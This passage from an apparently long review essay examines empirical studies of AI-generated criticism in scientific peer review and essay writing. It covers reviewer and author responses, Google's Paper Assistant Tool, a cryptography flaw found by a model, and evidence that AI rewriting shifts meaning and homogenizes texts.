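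An unchanged review is just as ambiguous, because the reviewer may have checked the feedback and rightly rejected it, or may never have opened it. Thakkar and colleagues did not include feedback they knew to be wrong, so their trial, like the studies of code review, cannot show how often reviewers would have accepted a false correction.

The trial also did not measure whether reviewers became better at finding errors in papers, which matters most for oversight. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper. The ICLR agent could help a reviewer explain a flaw more clearly, but it was not designed to point out one that the reviewer had missed. A review could therefore become longer, clearer and more polite but still overlook a mistake that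 should have led to the paper's rejection.

### What reviewers thought of the feedback

In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers who had received the agent's feedback and interviewed nine of them. In the survey, 78.4 percent said they had considered revising their review, and 56.9 percent said they had edited it. Nineteen described their edits, and most had added explanations or made their wording clearer. One reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions", which fits the trial's finding that scores hardly changed.

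Reviewers who did not revise their reviews often had reasons. Some found the suggestions redundant, and one said the agent had failed to recognize the action the review already proposed. An interviewee had asked authors for an additional experiment and explained why, but the agent suggested also asking why they had not done it. Others gave the feedback little thought. One lost interest after checking some of it, and another attributed the lack of revision to laziness. Even an interviewee who lengthened a comment from about 200 words to 250 on the agent's advice said the advice was not very useful.

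Chen and colleagues describe the arrangement as a role reversal, because the AI prompted the person rather than the other way around. Some reviewers resented this. One disliked the agent because it was "like a critic" and found fault with work that was already finished. But this timing also had an advantage, because all the reviewers had recorded their own judgment before they saw any feedback.

More experienced reviewers were less likely to edit their reviews (ρ = −0.30). Experienced contributors on GitHub similarly acted on fewer AI comments. Experienced reviewers may be more stubborn, or they may write better reviews and so receive less useful feedback. The result could also be due to chance, because Chen and colleagues tested several background characteristics and only this one was significantly related to editing (p = 0.037).

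The survey found no significant loss of ownership or accountability, but this is only limited reassurance. Participants rated the statement that using the AI made them feel less ownership of their review from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 3.94, almost exactly neutral. If hardly anyone had felt a loss, most answers would have been near the bottom of the scale. The answers varied widely (standard deviation 1.82), so some participants probably did feel less ownership. The average for accountability was 3.63, which was also not significantly different from neutral.

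The sample has other weaknesses. Chen and colleagues recruited through mailing lists, social media and flyers at the conference, and paid participants with a voucher. People with a strong interest in the feedback were probably more likely to respond, which may be why the reported editing rate was more than twice the 26.6 percent in the trial. About 88 percent of the survey participants were men, as were all nine interviewees, and only five of the 51 had reached doctoral level. All the answers were self-reported, some of them months after the reviewing ended.

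Self-reports can suggest larger benefits than randomized comparisons do, as Kim and colleagues found at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The organizers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models. Others could use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the papers. This was AI assistance rather than inverted oversight, because the reviewers chose what to ask. In a survey afterwards, 76 percent of reviewers who had used a language model said it improved their reviews and 57 percent said it made them more confident. But reviews of the same papers under the two policies were nearly identical in confidence, scores and ratings of review quality.

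The two results can both be true, because reviewers often broke the rules. In the survey, 22.5 percent of those under the ban admitted using a language model, which would shrink any difference between the groups. The organizers also assigned papers at random, and a separate comparison of these papers found slightly higher quality ratings where the policy allowed AI, but adjusting for review length halved the difference. Most users reported no change in their sense of ownership, while 20 percent reported an increase and 11 percent a decrease. Some also said that a model might have led them to change their final judgment. Such changes can go in both directions, so they are compatible with an average effect near zero on scores.

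### Four ratings from one AI critique

The ICLR agent commented on reviews that people had already written. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), Wang, Spinde and colleagues tried a design in which AI also writes the critique and people check it. They tested it on one paper, which ICLR had rejected in 2025. The four original reviewers had disagreed sharply, rating it 3, 6, 6 and 8. On ICLR's scale, 3 means reject, 5 and 6 are just below and just above the threshold for acceptance, and 8 means accept.

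In one half of the study, ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique of the paper without a rating. Four newly recruited people rated the paper after reading this critique. They could open the paper itself, but only two did. In the other half, which is closer to inverted oversight, the AI read the four original reviews without their ratings, estimated the rating each one implied, and flagged possible faults in the reviewing. Separately, the researchers had the AI rate and check its own critique.

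| Critique written by | Rating given by | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Four original reviewers | The same reviewers | 3, 6, 6, 8 |
| AI | Four recruited people | 5, 5, 5, 6 |
| Four original reviewers | AI | 6, 8, 6, 8 |
| AI | AI | 8 |

The recruited people agreed with one another far more closely than the original reviewers had. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored them. It listed many strengths and many weaknesses, which could lead anyone to give a borderline rating. People who had not opened the paper also had little else to base a rating on. If so, their agreement is weak evidence about the paper, because four people relying on one critique are not judging independently.

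But the evidence for anchoring is very thin. The researchers chose this paper partly because its reviewers disagreed so much, so a new group would probably have agreed more closely even without a shared critique. The original ratings also came after the authors' rebuttal, which the recruited people never saw. No comparison group rated the paper unaided or read a different critique. The two people who opened the paper both gave it a 5, so reading it did not visibly move their ratings away from the others'. A proper test would give several groups different critiques of the same papers and see whether the ratings followed the critiques.

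The AI may also have favored its own critique. It gave the critique an 8 and found no faults in it, while people who read the same text gave the paper 5 or 6. It flagged faults in all four human reviews. One example can't establish self-preference, and nobody independently checked whether the flags were right. The AI was hardest on the reviewer who had rated the paper 3. It inferred a 6 from that review and called it superficial, inaccurate and misguided. Yet the original conference and the experienced area chair who made the final recommendation in this study both rejected the paper, consistent with that reviewer's rating. The flags may still have been fair, since the review could have been poor even if its verdict was right.

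### The case for limiting evaluative authority

Wang and colleagues offer the study to show that their design can work, not to prove that it improves decisions. Their main argument does not depend on the study. They start from the premise that many of the judgments in a peer review can't be verified when the conference has to decide. Missing information is easy to confirm, but whether a paper is novel or important may not be clear for years.

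It follows, they argue, that better evaluators can solve only part of the problem. Training reviewers or AI models requires some standard of a correct judgment, and past reviews contain the same inconsistencies that the training should remove. Adding reviewers does not guarantee a correct answer either, and one poorly supported objection can still sway the decision. They therefore propose limiting how much influence a judgment has until someone else has examined it. They call this influence evaluative authority, and they set out four principles:

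- The person or system that writes a critique should not also decide alone how much it counts toward acceptance or rejection.
- Someone independent should check an important judgment before it affects the decision.
- Others should be able to challenge a judgment and have it revised or withdrawn.
- If a judgment influenced a decision and later proves poorly supported, the record should show this.

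The independent check covers three questions: whether evidence supports the claim, whether the reviewer understood the paper, and whether the problem is serious enough to justify its effect on the decision. For example, a reviewer may be right that a paper omits a comparison but wrong to reject it for that reason alone. The ICLR agent addressed parts of the first two questions, but it could not address the third because it never saw the scores.

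Wang and colleagues accept that the checker cannot verify novelty or importance any better than the reviewer can. So they treat disagreement between the two as a reason for the area chair to look more closely, without assuming that the checker is right. The benefit then depends on the chair having time to look and not simply deferring to the AI's flags.

The proposal could also save work. If a full review takes effort F and checking an existing critique takes effort S, four ordinary reviews take 4F. In the mixed design, two people write full reviews, which AI checks, and two others check a critique written by AI, for a total effort of 2F + 2S. This is less than 4F if checking is easier than reviewing, as all four recruited people found. But much of the saving comes from having fewer people read the paper closely. Two of the four final judgments would rest on the same AI critique, so both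 checkers could miss a flaw that the critique omits.

The design would also give AI more influence over reviewers than the ICLR agent had. ICLR reviewers could ignore the agent without consequences, because nobody involved in deciding on the paper saw its feedback. Under this proposal, the AI's objections to a review would go to the area chair, who might give that review less weight. Wang and colleagues hope this would encourage reviewers to justify their claims more carefully. It could also encourage them to write whatever the AI is least likely to flag, even when they disagree with it. The study could not test this because the original reviewers had written their reviews before it began.

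## Researchers who received AI criticism of their papers

Authors can do more than reviewers with criticism of a paper, because authors can redo an analysis or withdraw a claim. Since late 2025, several large conferences have given or offered authors AI criticism. But the main randomized evidence on how authors respond comes from a 2024 experiment with preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review.

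### Feedback on arXiv preprints

Scientists in many fields post preprints on the website arXiv, which records every revised version. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used these records to test whether AI feedback leads authors to revise. The study covered 31,020 papers in 150 fields, first posted between January and June 2024. For 15,542 randomly chosen papers, the researchers emailed the authors a private link to comments from a language-model system, which reviewed the paper, suggested other titles and checked the grammar. They sent nothing for the other 15,478 papers, which served as the control group. Wang and colleagues report delivering feedback on more than 31,000 preprints and to more than 45,000 researchers, but these totals include the control group, and only about half of the papers received feedback.

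Over the next month, authors in the control group posted an average of 0.039 revisions per paper, and those sent feedback posted 0.044, a relative increase of 12.55 percent (p < 0.05). That is about one extra revision for every 200 papers, or fewer than 80 across the whole feedback group.

The design probably kept the effect small. The email was unsolicited and arrived one to five months after the authors posted the paper, and the average includes people who never opened it. Reviewers in the ICLR 2025 trial got their feedback much sooner and revised far more often.

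The email may also have prompted some revisions by reminding researchers about their papers. Wang and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because researchers in the feedback group later used language models more and seemed to make more substantial changes. Neither reason is strong, because an email that demonstrates an AI tool could encourage people to try such tools even if the comments were poor, and the difference in substantial changes was only a tendency in an exploratory analysis.

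Authors with fewer advantages responded most. Revisions rose by 26.4 percent for papers that cited less earlier work, and by 19.9 percent for papers with no contacted author in a country where English is an official language. They rose by about as much for early-career authors and less-cited authors. The effects in the opposite groups were not distinguishable from zero. This difference in significance does not prove that the groups differ, but the pattern resembles the one on GitHub and at ICLR, where experienced people acted on less of the AI's feedback. Wang and colleagues suggest that AI feedback could be an equalizer, since these authors often have fewer colleagues to ask for criticism. These authors may also have responded more because they find it harder to tell when a comment is wrong, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

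The feedback, sent in a single email, also seems to have slightly increased authors' own use of AI. Among authors whose earlier writing showed little sign of AI use, a detection program estimated that language models had produced 15.0 percent of the text in the feedback group's abstracts over the following year, compared with 14.2 percent in the control group. The detector is imprecise, and most of the rise also occurred in the control group.

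When Wang and colleagues compared original and revised papers, they found little difference between the groups in corrections to language and formatting. The feedback group tended to make more changes of substance, for example to what a paper said about ethics or novelty. But the researchers did not match these changes to particular comments, and nobody rated the papers before and after. The experiment therefore shows that AI feedback made a few more authors revise, but not whether they followed the advice or whether their papers improved.

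### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) gives authors much more thorough criticism while they are already revising. Conferences offer it shortly before their submission deadlines, and only the authors see the result. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model asked once to check a whole paper often fails because it cannot examine every part in depth. Asking it many times finds more errors but produces many false alarms. If each run lists ten possible problems and has a one-in-ten chance of including a critical error, an author would have to check about 100 claims to find one such error.

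PAT instead divides the paper into parts by theme, such as theory and experiments, and gives the harder parts more computing time. Separate AI agents check each part with access to the whole paper. Another agent then merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch references to papers or theorems that do not exist.

Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on 26 papers in mathematics and computer science with 29 known errors, all of which had led to a correction or retraction. PAT found 26 of the errors, while a single request to the same model found 16. Jayaram and colleagues do not report the number of false alarms. The test used a newer model than PAT used at its first two conferences, so authors at those conferences may have received weaker reviews.

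The first of these conferences was the 2026 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), where researchers had opted in for more than 80 percent of the papers submitted by the end of the experiment. The second was the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where researchers used PAT on about 4,500 papers, fewer than one in five submissions. Google then offered an updated version at two other large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS 2026 and ICLR 2027. *No. 030* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, reports that the pilots covered more than 15,000 submissions before Google released a public successor, Deep Review, in October.

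The published survey results differ. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) report in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* that 97 percent of STOC respondents found the feedback helpful, but they counted only those who let Google publish their answers. Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues give 94 percent in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*. The 92.7 percent in Jayaram and colleagues' research paper is the best documented figure because they state the number of responses and which ratings they counted.

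The ICML figures are further apart. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that 73.3 percent of 869 respondents called the feedback "very" or "mostly" helpful. The research paper gives 90.7 percent of 733 respondents for what looks like the same question. If every respondent answered the question, leaving out 136 responses cannot explain the difference, because 90.7 percent of 733 is 665 people and 73.3 percent of 869 is 637. One of the figures may be a mistake, or the research paper's figure may also include a lower rating. The retrospective covers more responses, so its figure is safer to use.

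| Authors who answered the survey | STOC 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Said it made the paper clearer | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| Found the feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Spent over an hour fixing a gap in the theory that PAT had found | 11.6% | 35.4% of those with theory |
| Ran new experiments because of it | not reported | 31% of those with experiments |

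Some of the changes were large. One STOC author said PAT had found a bug that "evaded us for months", and that fixing it meant changing and adding seven or eight pages of technical content. For NeurIPS, *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) says only that 54.4 percent of respondents reported "an improvement in performance". This could mean the performance of the tool or of something in the papers.

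The result on factual accuracy may be the most informative for oversight. At both conferences, more than a third of respondents did not describe the feedback as mostly factual, yet most of them found it helpful and nearly all wanted to use it again. Authors apparently value an AI critic that is often wrong if it sometimes finds a serious error. That is reasonable as long as they check what it says. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff say that authors, as experts, readily told good comments from bad ones, but a survey can't confirm this, because an author who accepted a false comment would probably not know to report it.

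Response bias is another problem. The 869 ICML responses amount to about one for every five papers, and authors who got something useful were probably more likely to answer. Even if every respondent's paper had included experiments, 31 percent would be 269 people, equivalent to about 6 percent of the papers in the program. The true share could be much higher, but the survey doesn't show that it is.

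The pilots also had no control group, and the organizers have not reported whether papers checked by PAT contained fewer errors or did better in review. A conference with limited places for PAT could test this by assigning them at random and having reviewers look for errors without knowing which papers had used it. Jayaram and colleagues also acknowledge that if authors use AI to remove obvious faults, weak papers may look stronger and human reviewers may have to work harder to recognize them.

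### A flaw in a cryptography paper

One well-documented case shows what checking an AI's criticism can involve. The cryptographers Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev had posted a preprint claiming a major advance in SNARGs (succinct non-interactive arguments), which are very short proofs that a computation is correct. With a SNARG, a phone could send a long calculation to a remote server and confirm the answer without repeating the work or trusting the server. Guan and Yogev claimed to have built SNARGs for a very broad class of problems using only one standard assumption, that a mathematical problem called learning with errors is hard to solve. Cryptographers had long tried to do this.

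*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google researchers gave the preprint to an internal language model and told it to write a review, look for mistakes in that review, revise it, and repeat the process. The final review pointed to a mismatch between a definition and the construction that was supposed to satisfy it.

The construction uses randomly chosen values to turn a long proof into a short digest, which the paper calls a shadow. The definition required that whenever two valid proofs agreed on a certain part, their shadows would be identical for every choice of random values. In the construction, the shadows were identical only with high probability. If they matched for all but one in a million choices, for example, someone choosing at random would almost never notice a problem, but an attacker could search for the exception.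 The security argument relied on the definition's stricter requirement, so an attacker who found an exception might be able to produce a convincing proof of a false statement.

The Google researchers then sent the criticism to two other cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, who examined it and the preprint. They confirmed that the gap was real and that the main theorem did not follow, but said the model had also flagged less relevant issues. The researchers contacted Guan and Yogev only after this, and the two agreed and added a note in red to the preprint. Guan and Yogev later withdrew the main claim but kept other parts of the work, according to Mohnblatt (2026) in *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*.

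Guan and Yogev were right to accept the criticism. Finding the mismatch required close reading of a long technical paper, but once someone had pointed it out, an expert could check it by comparing the definition with the construction. After that check, the case for withdrawing the claim depended on the mathematics, not on the model's reliability. This was not strictly deference, because people checked the criticism before accepting it. A reader who can't follow the mathematics can also sensibly accept the conclusion, since the authors and two independent experts agree with it.

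This kind of verification has limits. Jain and Jin saw the model's criticism before forming their own view, which could have anchored them, although that is unlikely with a precise mathematical claim. Checking a criticism also doesn't reveal errors the model missed. The case is also a success that Google chose to publish. Mohnblatt points out that the account leaves unclear whether the less relevant issues included false ones, and how often the method would work on a large sample of papers. Two experts cannot examine every comment on thousands of submissions, so most authors have to check the comments themselves, often with a deadline approaching.

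### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

PAT's comments were private and optional, but the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence added a clearly labelled AI review to all 22,977 papers that entered full review in the main track of its 2026 meeting, AAAI-26. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot. A system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

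The AI review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. But the people who decided which papers advanced to the second phase could read it, and authors could respond only if their paper advanced. Authors therefore had more reason to worry about a mistaken comment in this review than in one from PAT.

Participants rated reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a five-point scale. The AI reviews did better than the human ones on six of nine qualities and worse on three. The table gives the AI reviews' five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

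| Quality of the review | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors accurately | AI better by 0.67 |
| Raised points the reader had not considered | AI better by 0.61 |
| Suggested useful improvements to presentation | AI better by 0.54 |
| Suggested useful improvements to research design | AI better by 0.49 |
| Was thorough | AI better by 0.48 |
| Overemphasized minor issues | AI worse by 0.38 |
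| Made technical errors of its own | AI worse by 0.22 |
| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | AI worse by 0.11 |

Participants thus thought the AI was better at finding technical errors but also more likely to make them. In written comments, they complained most often that it judged novelty and significance poorly. A separate test by Biswas and colleagues supports this complaint. They used a language model to plant 783 errors in copies of published papers, and the system found 64 percent of them. It found 76 percent of the correctness errors but only 45 percent of the errors about a paper's significance. An author or reviewer who treated its review as complete would have missed more than a third of the planted errors.

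The ratings may be biased because the survey was voluntary and respondents knew which reviews came from an AI. The mix of respondents also differed, with authors supplying 65 percent of the 3,825 responses about human reviews but only 29 percent of the 2,009 about AI reviews. If authors judge human reviewers more harshly than reviewers judge one another, the combined figures make the AI look better than it should. Authors did prefer AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and chairs did.

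Only 13.8 percent of the reviewers and chairs surveyed said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6 percent said it had not. As with the unrevised reviews at ICLR, this does not show how many of them had considered the AI's points. Some may also have been influenced without noticing. Because every paper got an AI review, there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews changed decisions or led authors to improve their papers. Some respondents feared that authors would start writing to please the AI and that reviewers would gradually lose their skill, but the pilot measured neither.

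### A trial with economists

A trial now under way, *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, could supply some of the missing outcome data. Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026) registered it in January with a planned sample of 128 researchers, then in April raised the target to 504 and set a start date of May 11, 2026. The participants are doctoral students and economists within five years of their doctorate. Half get immediate access to a specialized AI tool that gives detailed feedback on their papers. The other half work as usual, which may include using general-purpose AI, and get the tool after 12 months. The trial runs for 24 months, but only the first 12 months compare people who have the tool with people who don't.

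The study's main advantage over the conference surveys is that it measures what other people think of the work. The researchers plan to count how often journals reject a paper without review and how often they invite the author to revise and resubmit. They will also count the papers each participant submits and circulates. Fewer immediate rejections in the group with the tool would be much better evidence of improvement than authors' satisfaction, but would not show that the papers contained fewer errors, since editors also respond to clear writing and fashionable topics.

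The trial also measures whether the tool helps doctoral students more than economists who have finished their doctorates, which would test the equalizing effect suggested by the arXiv experiment. With 504 participants, it can reliably detect only a difference of half a standard deviation or more between the two groups. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take 3,140 participants. Twelve months is also short for journal publishing, so early rejections will probably be more informative than final acceptances.

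One secondary measure will be a weak indicator of quality. At the end, part of the same AI tool will score everyone's papers, and authors who have followed its advice for a year may score well simply because they have learned what it scores highly. The plan does not test whether participants can find flaws in a paper without the tool. Adding such a test at 12 months, before the second group gets access, would show whether a year of AI criticism had made the first group better or worse at checking research themselves.

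## Essays revised with AI: changed meaning and growing similarity

The scientists in the previous studies mostly received comments and revised their papers themselves, but people who want help with an essay often ask a language model to rewrite it. The rewritten essay may say something its author did not mean. Essays by different people may also become more alike, which researchers call homogenization. Most of the evidence for both effects comes from studies of rewriting, so it applies only partly to AI criticism.

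### How researchers compare meanings

To compare many texts by meaning, researchers usually convert each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. Developers train these models to give similar lists to texts with similar content. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

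similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. If the lists had only two numbers, texts at (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and texts at (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0.

Embeddings reflect vocabulary and tone as well as meaning, so a formal and a chatty version of the same argument have somewhat different embeddings. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning but hardly change its embedding. Researchers who use embeddings therefore also need to read some of the texts.

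### Essays from before ChatGPT

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared how students and AI models revised the same drafts using the same comments. The drafts were 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, then revised after receiving comments from a human expert. The researchers gave the original drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, all smaller than their makers' best models. They tried five instructions: improve the essay in general, make only necessary corrections, fix only the grammar, complete the essay, or expand its ideas.

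In the researchers' map of the embeddings, the students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models moved the essays further and mostly in one direction, into an area where no student's essay lay. The shifts were largest when the models completed or expanded an essay, but were still considerable under the minimal and grammar-only instructions.

A shared direction does not by itself make essays more alike, because essays that all move equally far in the same direction stay the same distance apart. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the revised essays were less diverse, but the map is better evidence of a systematic change than of homogenization. Some of that change was in style. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives and 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns, while the students typically changed the frequency of each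 type of word by less than 5 percent.

Some edits also changed the argument. One student wrote that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also removed the "perhaps" and kept the conclusion that America was not ready, even though it no longer followed. A student who accepted this as a grammar correction would have unknowingly deferred to the model on the substance of the essay. Abdulhai and colleagues say the models frequently changed conclusions, generally in favor of self-driving cars, but this claim is based on a qualitative reading of the essays.

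In the grammar-only test, the models also received the expert's comments, some of which concerned content and could have prompted changes in meaning. The comments are unlikely to be the main cause, though, because changes in emotional language were even larger without them. The students' smaller revisions were not necessarily better, since some students may have ignored good advice because following it was too much work.

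### People who chose how much to use AI

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to the language model GPT-4o-mini, and the other 45 wrote without one. Twenty-eight of the 55 used the model lightly or not at all, which the researchers defined as generating less than 40 percent of the text with it. The rest were heavy users.

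The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the control group. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than the control group did, but were about as satisfied with them.

The comparison is weakened because access to the model was randomly assigned, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write. Neutral essays would then have been more common among heavy users even if the model had no effect. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, because the two groups would differ only by access and chance. It would, however, understate the effect of heavy use, since about half of the 55 hardly used the model.

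Some indirect evidence suggests that the model did have an effect. If the difference came only from who chose heavy use, light users should have differed from the control group in the opposite direction, because the 55 heavy and light users together would match the 45 people in the control group. Instead, the light users' essays resembled the control group's on a map of embeddings, and the two groups rated their essays similarly. Light users who consulted the model mostly asked for information or writing advice, which is much closer to criticism than to rewriting. Their results suggest that advice need not make essays more alike, although they too chose how to use the model.

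### Whether writers correct the AI's version

Authors can undo unwanted changes only if they notice them and care enough to act. In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals. For each proposal, Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote another version based on the person's notes, finished paragraph or numerical rating of the proposal. The researchers asked participants to edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

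Participants edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, usually slightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63 percent of the time. More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which involved AI. They judged the writers of the AI versions to be clearer, more confident by 7.8 points out of 100, and more extreme in their opinions by 4.5 points. The AI paragraphs also received more uniform ratings on 22 of 29 qualities. One reason was that AI changed how weaker writers came across the most. For example, it raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers who had seemed unsure, but by only 2.6 for those who had already seemed confident.

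These effects were smaller when the model had a draft to work from. Readers' impressions shifted by an average of 10.5 points across 20 qualities when the model was given only a person's rating of the proposal. The average shift was 6.0 points when the model was asked to improve the person's finished paragraph and 4.8 when it was asked to rewrite it.

Different requests to the models may explain why writers' opinions appeared more extreme in Röttger and colleagues' study but neutral in Abdulhai and colleagues' study. Röttger and colleagues gave the models each writer's position, and the models argued for it. A heavy user in Abdulhai and colleagues' study could ask a model about money and happiness without taking a side, and might get a balanced answer.

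The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study generally did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 people, warning some of them that AI tended to do this had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI text or preferred it. They may have accepted this drawback because they liked the text in other ways. In the main study, just over half of those who preferred an AI paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than the paragraph they had written themselves.

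People edit more when they have a reason to. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people with backgrounds in computer science to each edit three paper abstracts for an imaginary conference. Participants could win a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted one of their three abstracts, chosen at random. Some participants edited the original abstracts of published papers, and others edited versions written by GPT-4o. Within each group, only some were told the source.

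| Abstract provided | Source disclosed to the editor | Size of edits (mean characters) | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-generated | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-generated | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

The size of the edits is the smallest number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other. Telling participants that a person had written the abstract significantly reduced their edits (p = 0.045), which Hazra and colleagues suggest was due to social restraint. Telling them that it came from AI had a smaller effect that could be due to chance (p = 0.176).

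This does not establish that people respond differently to the two labels. The edits shrank by 62 characters in one case and 35 in the other, and the reported figures imply a standard error of about 40 characters for the difference between the two reductions. The results do suggest that knowing a text came from AI did not make participants edit it more heavily. They may have edited it better, since reviewers accepted more of those abstracts, but that difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.081).

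When participants did not know an abstract's source, those without a doctorate made larger edits to human abstracts than to AI ones, while those with a doctorate edited the AI abstracts more. Participants also edited less when they found an abstract easy to read. It may therefore be mainly less experienced writers who fail to scrutinize fluent AI text.

### Better essays with more uniform structure

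A larger study, *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), examines the quality of essays separately from their variety. It used 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the US Electoral College. GPT-5-mini rewrote each essay three times, without student involvement. One prompt asked only for improvement, another asked for a stronger argument with counterarguments and rebuttals, and a third asked the model to rewrite the essay in its own way. The model also wrote 1,375 essays from scratch, bringing the total to 6,875.

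The larger model GPT-5 then scored every essay. Average quality rose from 2.69 out of 6 for the originals to between 4.23 and 4.74 for the rewritten versions. To measure homogenization, Inoshita and colleagues compared how widely scores varied before and after:

homogenization = 1 − (variance after / variance before)

A value of 0.78 means 78 percent of the variance disappeared, and a negative value means the essays became more varied. The table shows the same results as percentage changes in variance.

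| Aspect of the essay | General improvement | Stronger argument | Free rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical links within and between paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The model brought nearly all essays to the same level of cohesion, meaning how well their parts connect. Under the general prompt, the average cohesion score rose from 2.09 out of 5 to 4.07 for the least cohesive third of essays, and from 3.49 to 4.12 for the most cohesive third. This convergence may be welcome, because a teacher would be glad to see the most disjointed essays improve. The loss of structural originality is more worrying. The average originality score of the 34 most original essays fell from 2.86 to 2.05, although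 some of this fall is probably a statistical artifact, since essays picked for unusually high scores tend to score lower when measured again.

The instruction affected the results for depth of argument. When the prompt named weaknesses to address, the model seems to have developed different essays to different degrees. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that specific prompts can reverse homogenization. But they tested only one specific prompt, and it also produced much longer essays, so they cannot tell whether specificity, length or the request for counterarguments made the difference.

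Another limitation is that GPT-5 scored the essays and may overrate text from GPT-5-mini, a closely related model. It gave the highest quality scores to the free rewrites, which were least required to preserve the student's work. It may also give about 4 out of 5 for cohesion to almost any fluent text, which would make the essays look more uniform than human readers would find them. Inoshita and colleagues acknowledge that real students might reject some of the changes, or that their essays might become even more similar over several rounds with the model.

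### One critic for many authors

A critic can make writing more uniform without rewriting any of it, if it gives many authors the same advice. One teacher may care most about evidence and another about style, so students with different teachers get different comments. If all the students use the same AI critic, every draft gets that critic's usual comments. Authors who follow them will add similar material, and problems the critic tends to miss may remain in all their essays.

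Peer reviews of different papers appear to be slightly more alike when they are written by AI. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews from the ICLR 2026 conference, 21 percent of which a detection program had labelled as AI-generated. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if both were AI-generated, compared with 0.467 among the other reviews. If the similarities are roughly normally distributed, a random pair of AI reviews would be more alike than a random pair of the others about 58 percent of the time.

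The differences were much larger when the researchers used GPT-5.1 and Claude to generate reviews of 60 papers. GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.646 and Claude's 0.553, compared with 0.470 for the conference's own reviews. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's reviews appeared for fewer than 1 percent. Each model always received the same instructions, while real reviewers use various models and prompts and may add their own points. The simulation therefore better represents a whole conference or school adopting a single AI critic.

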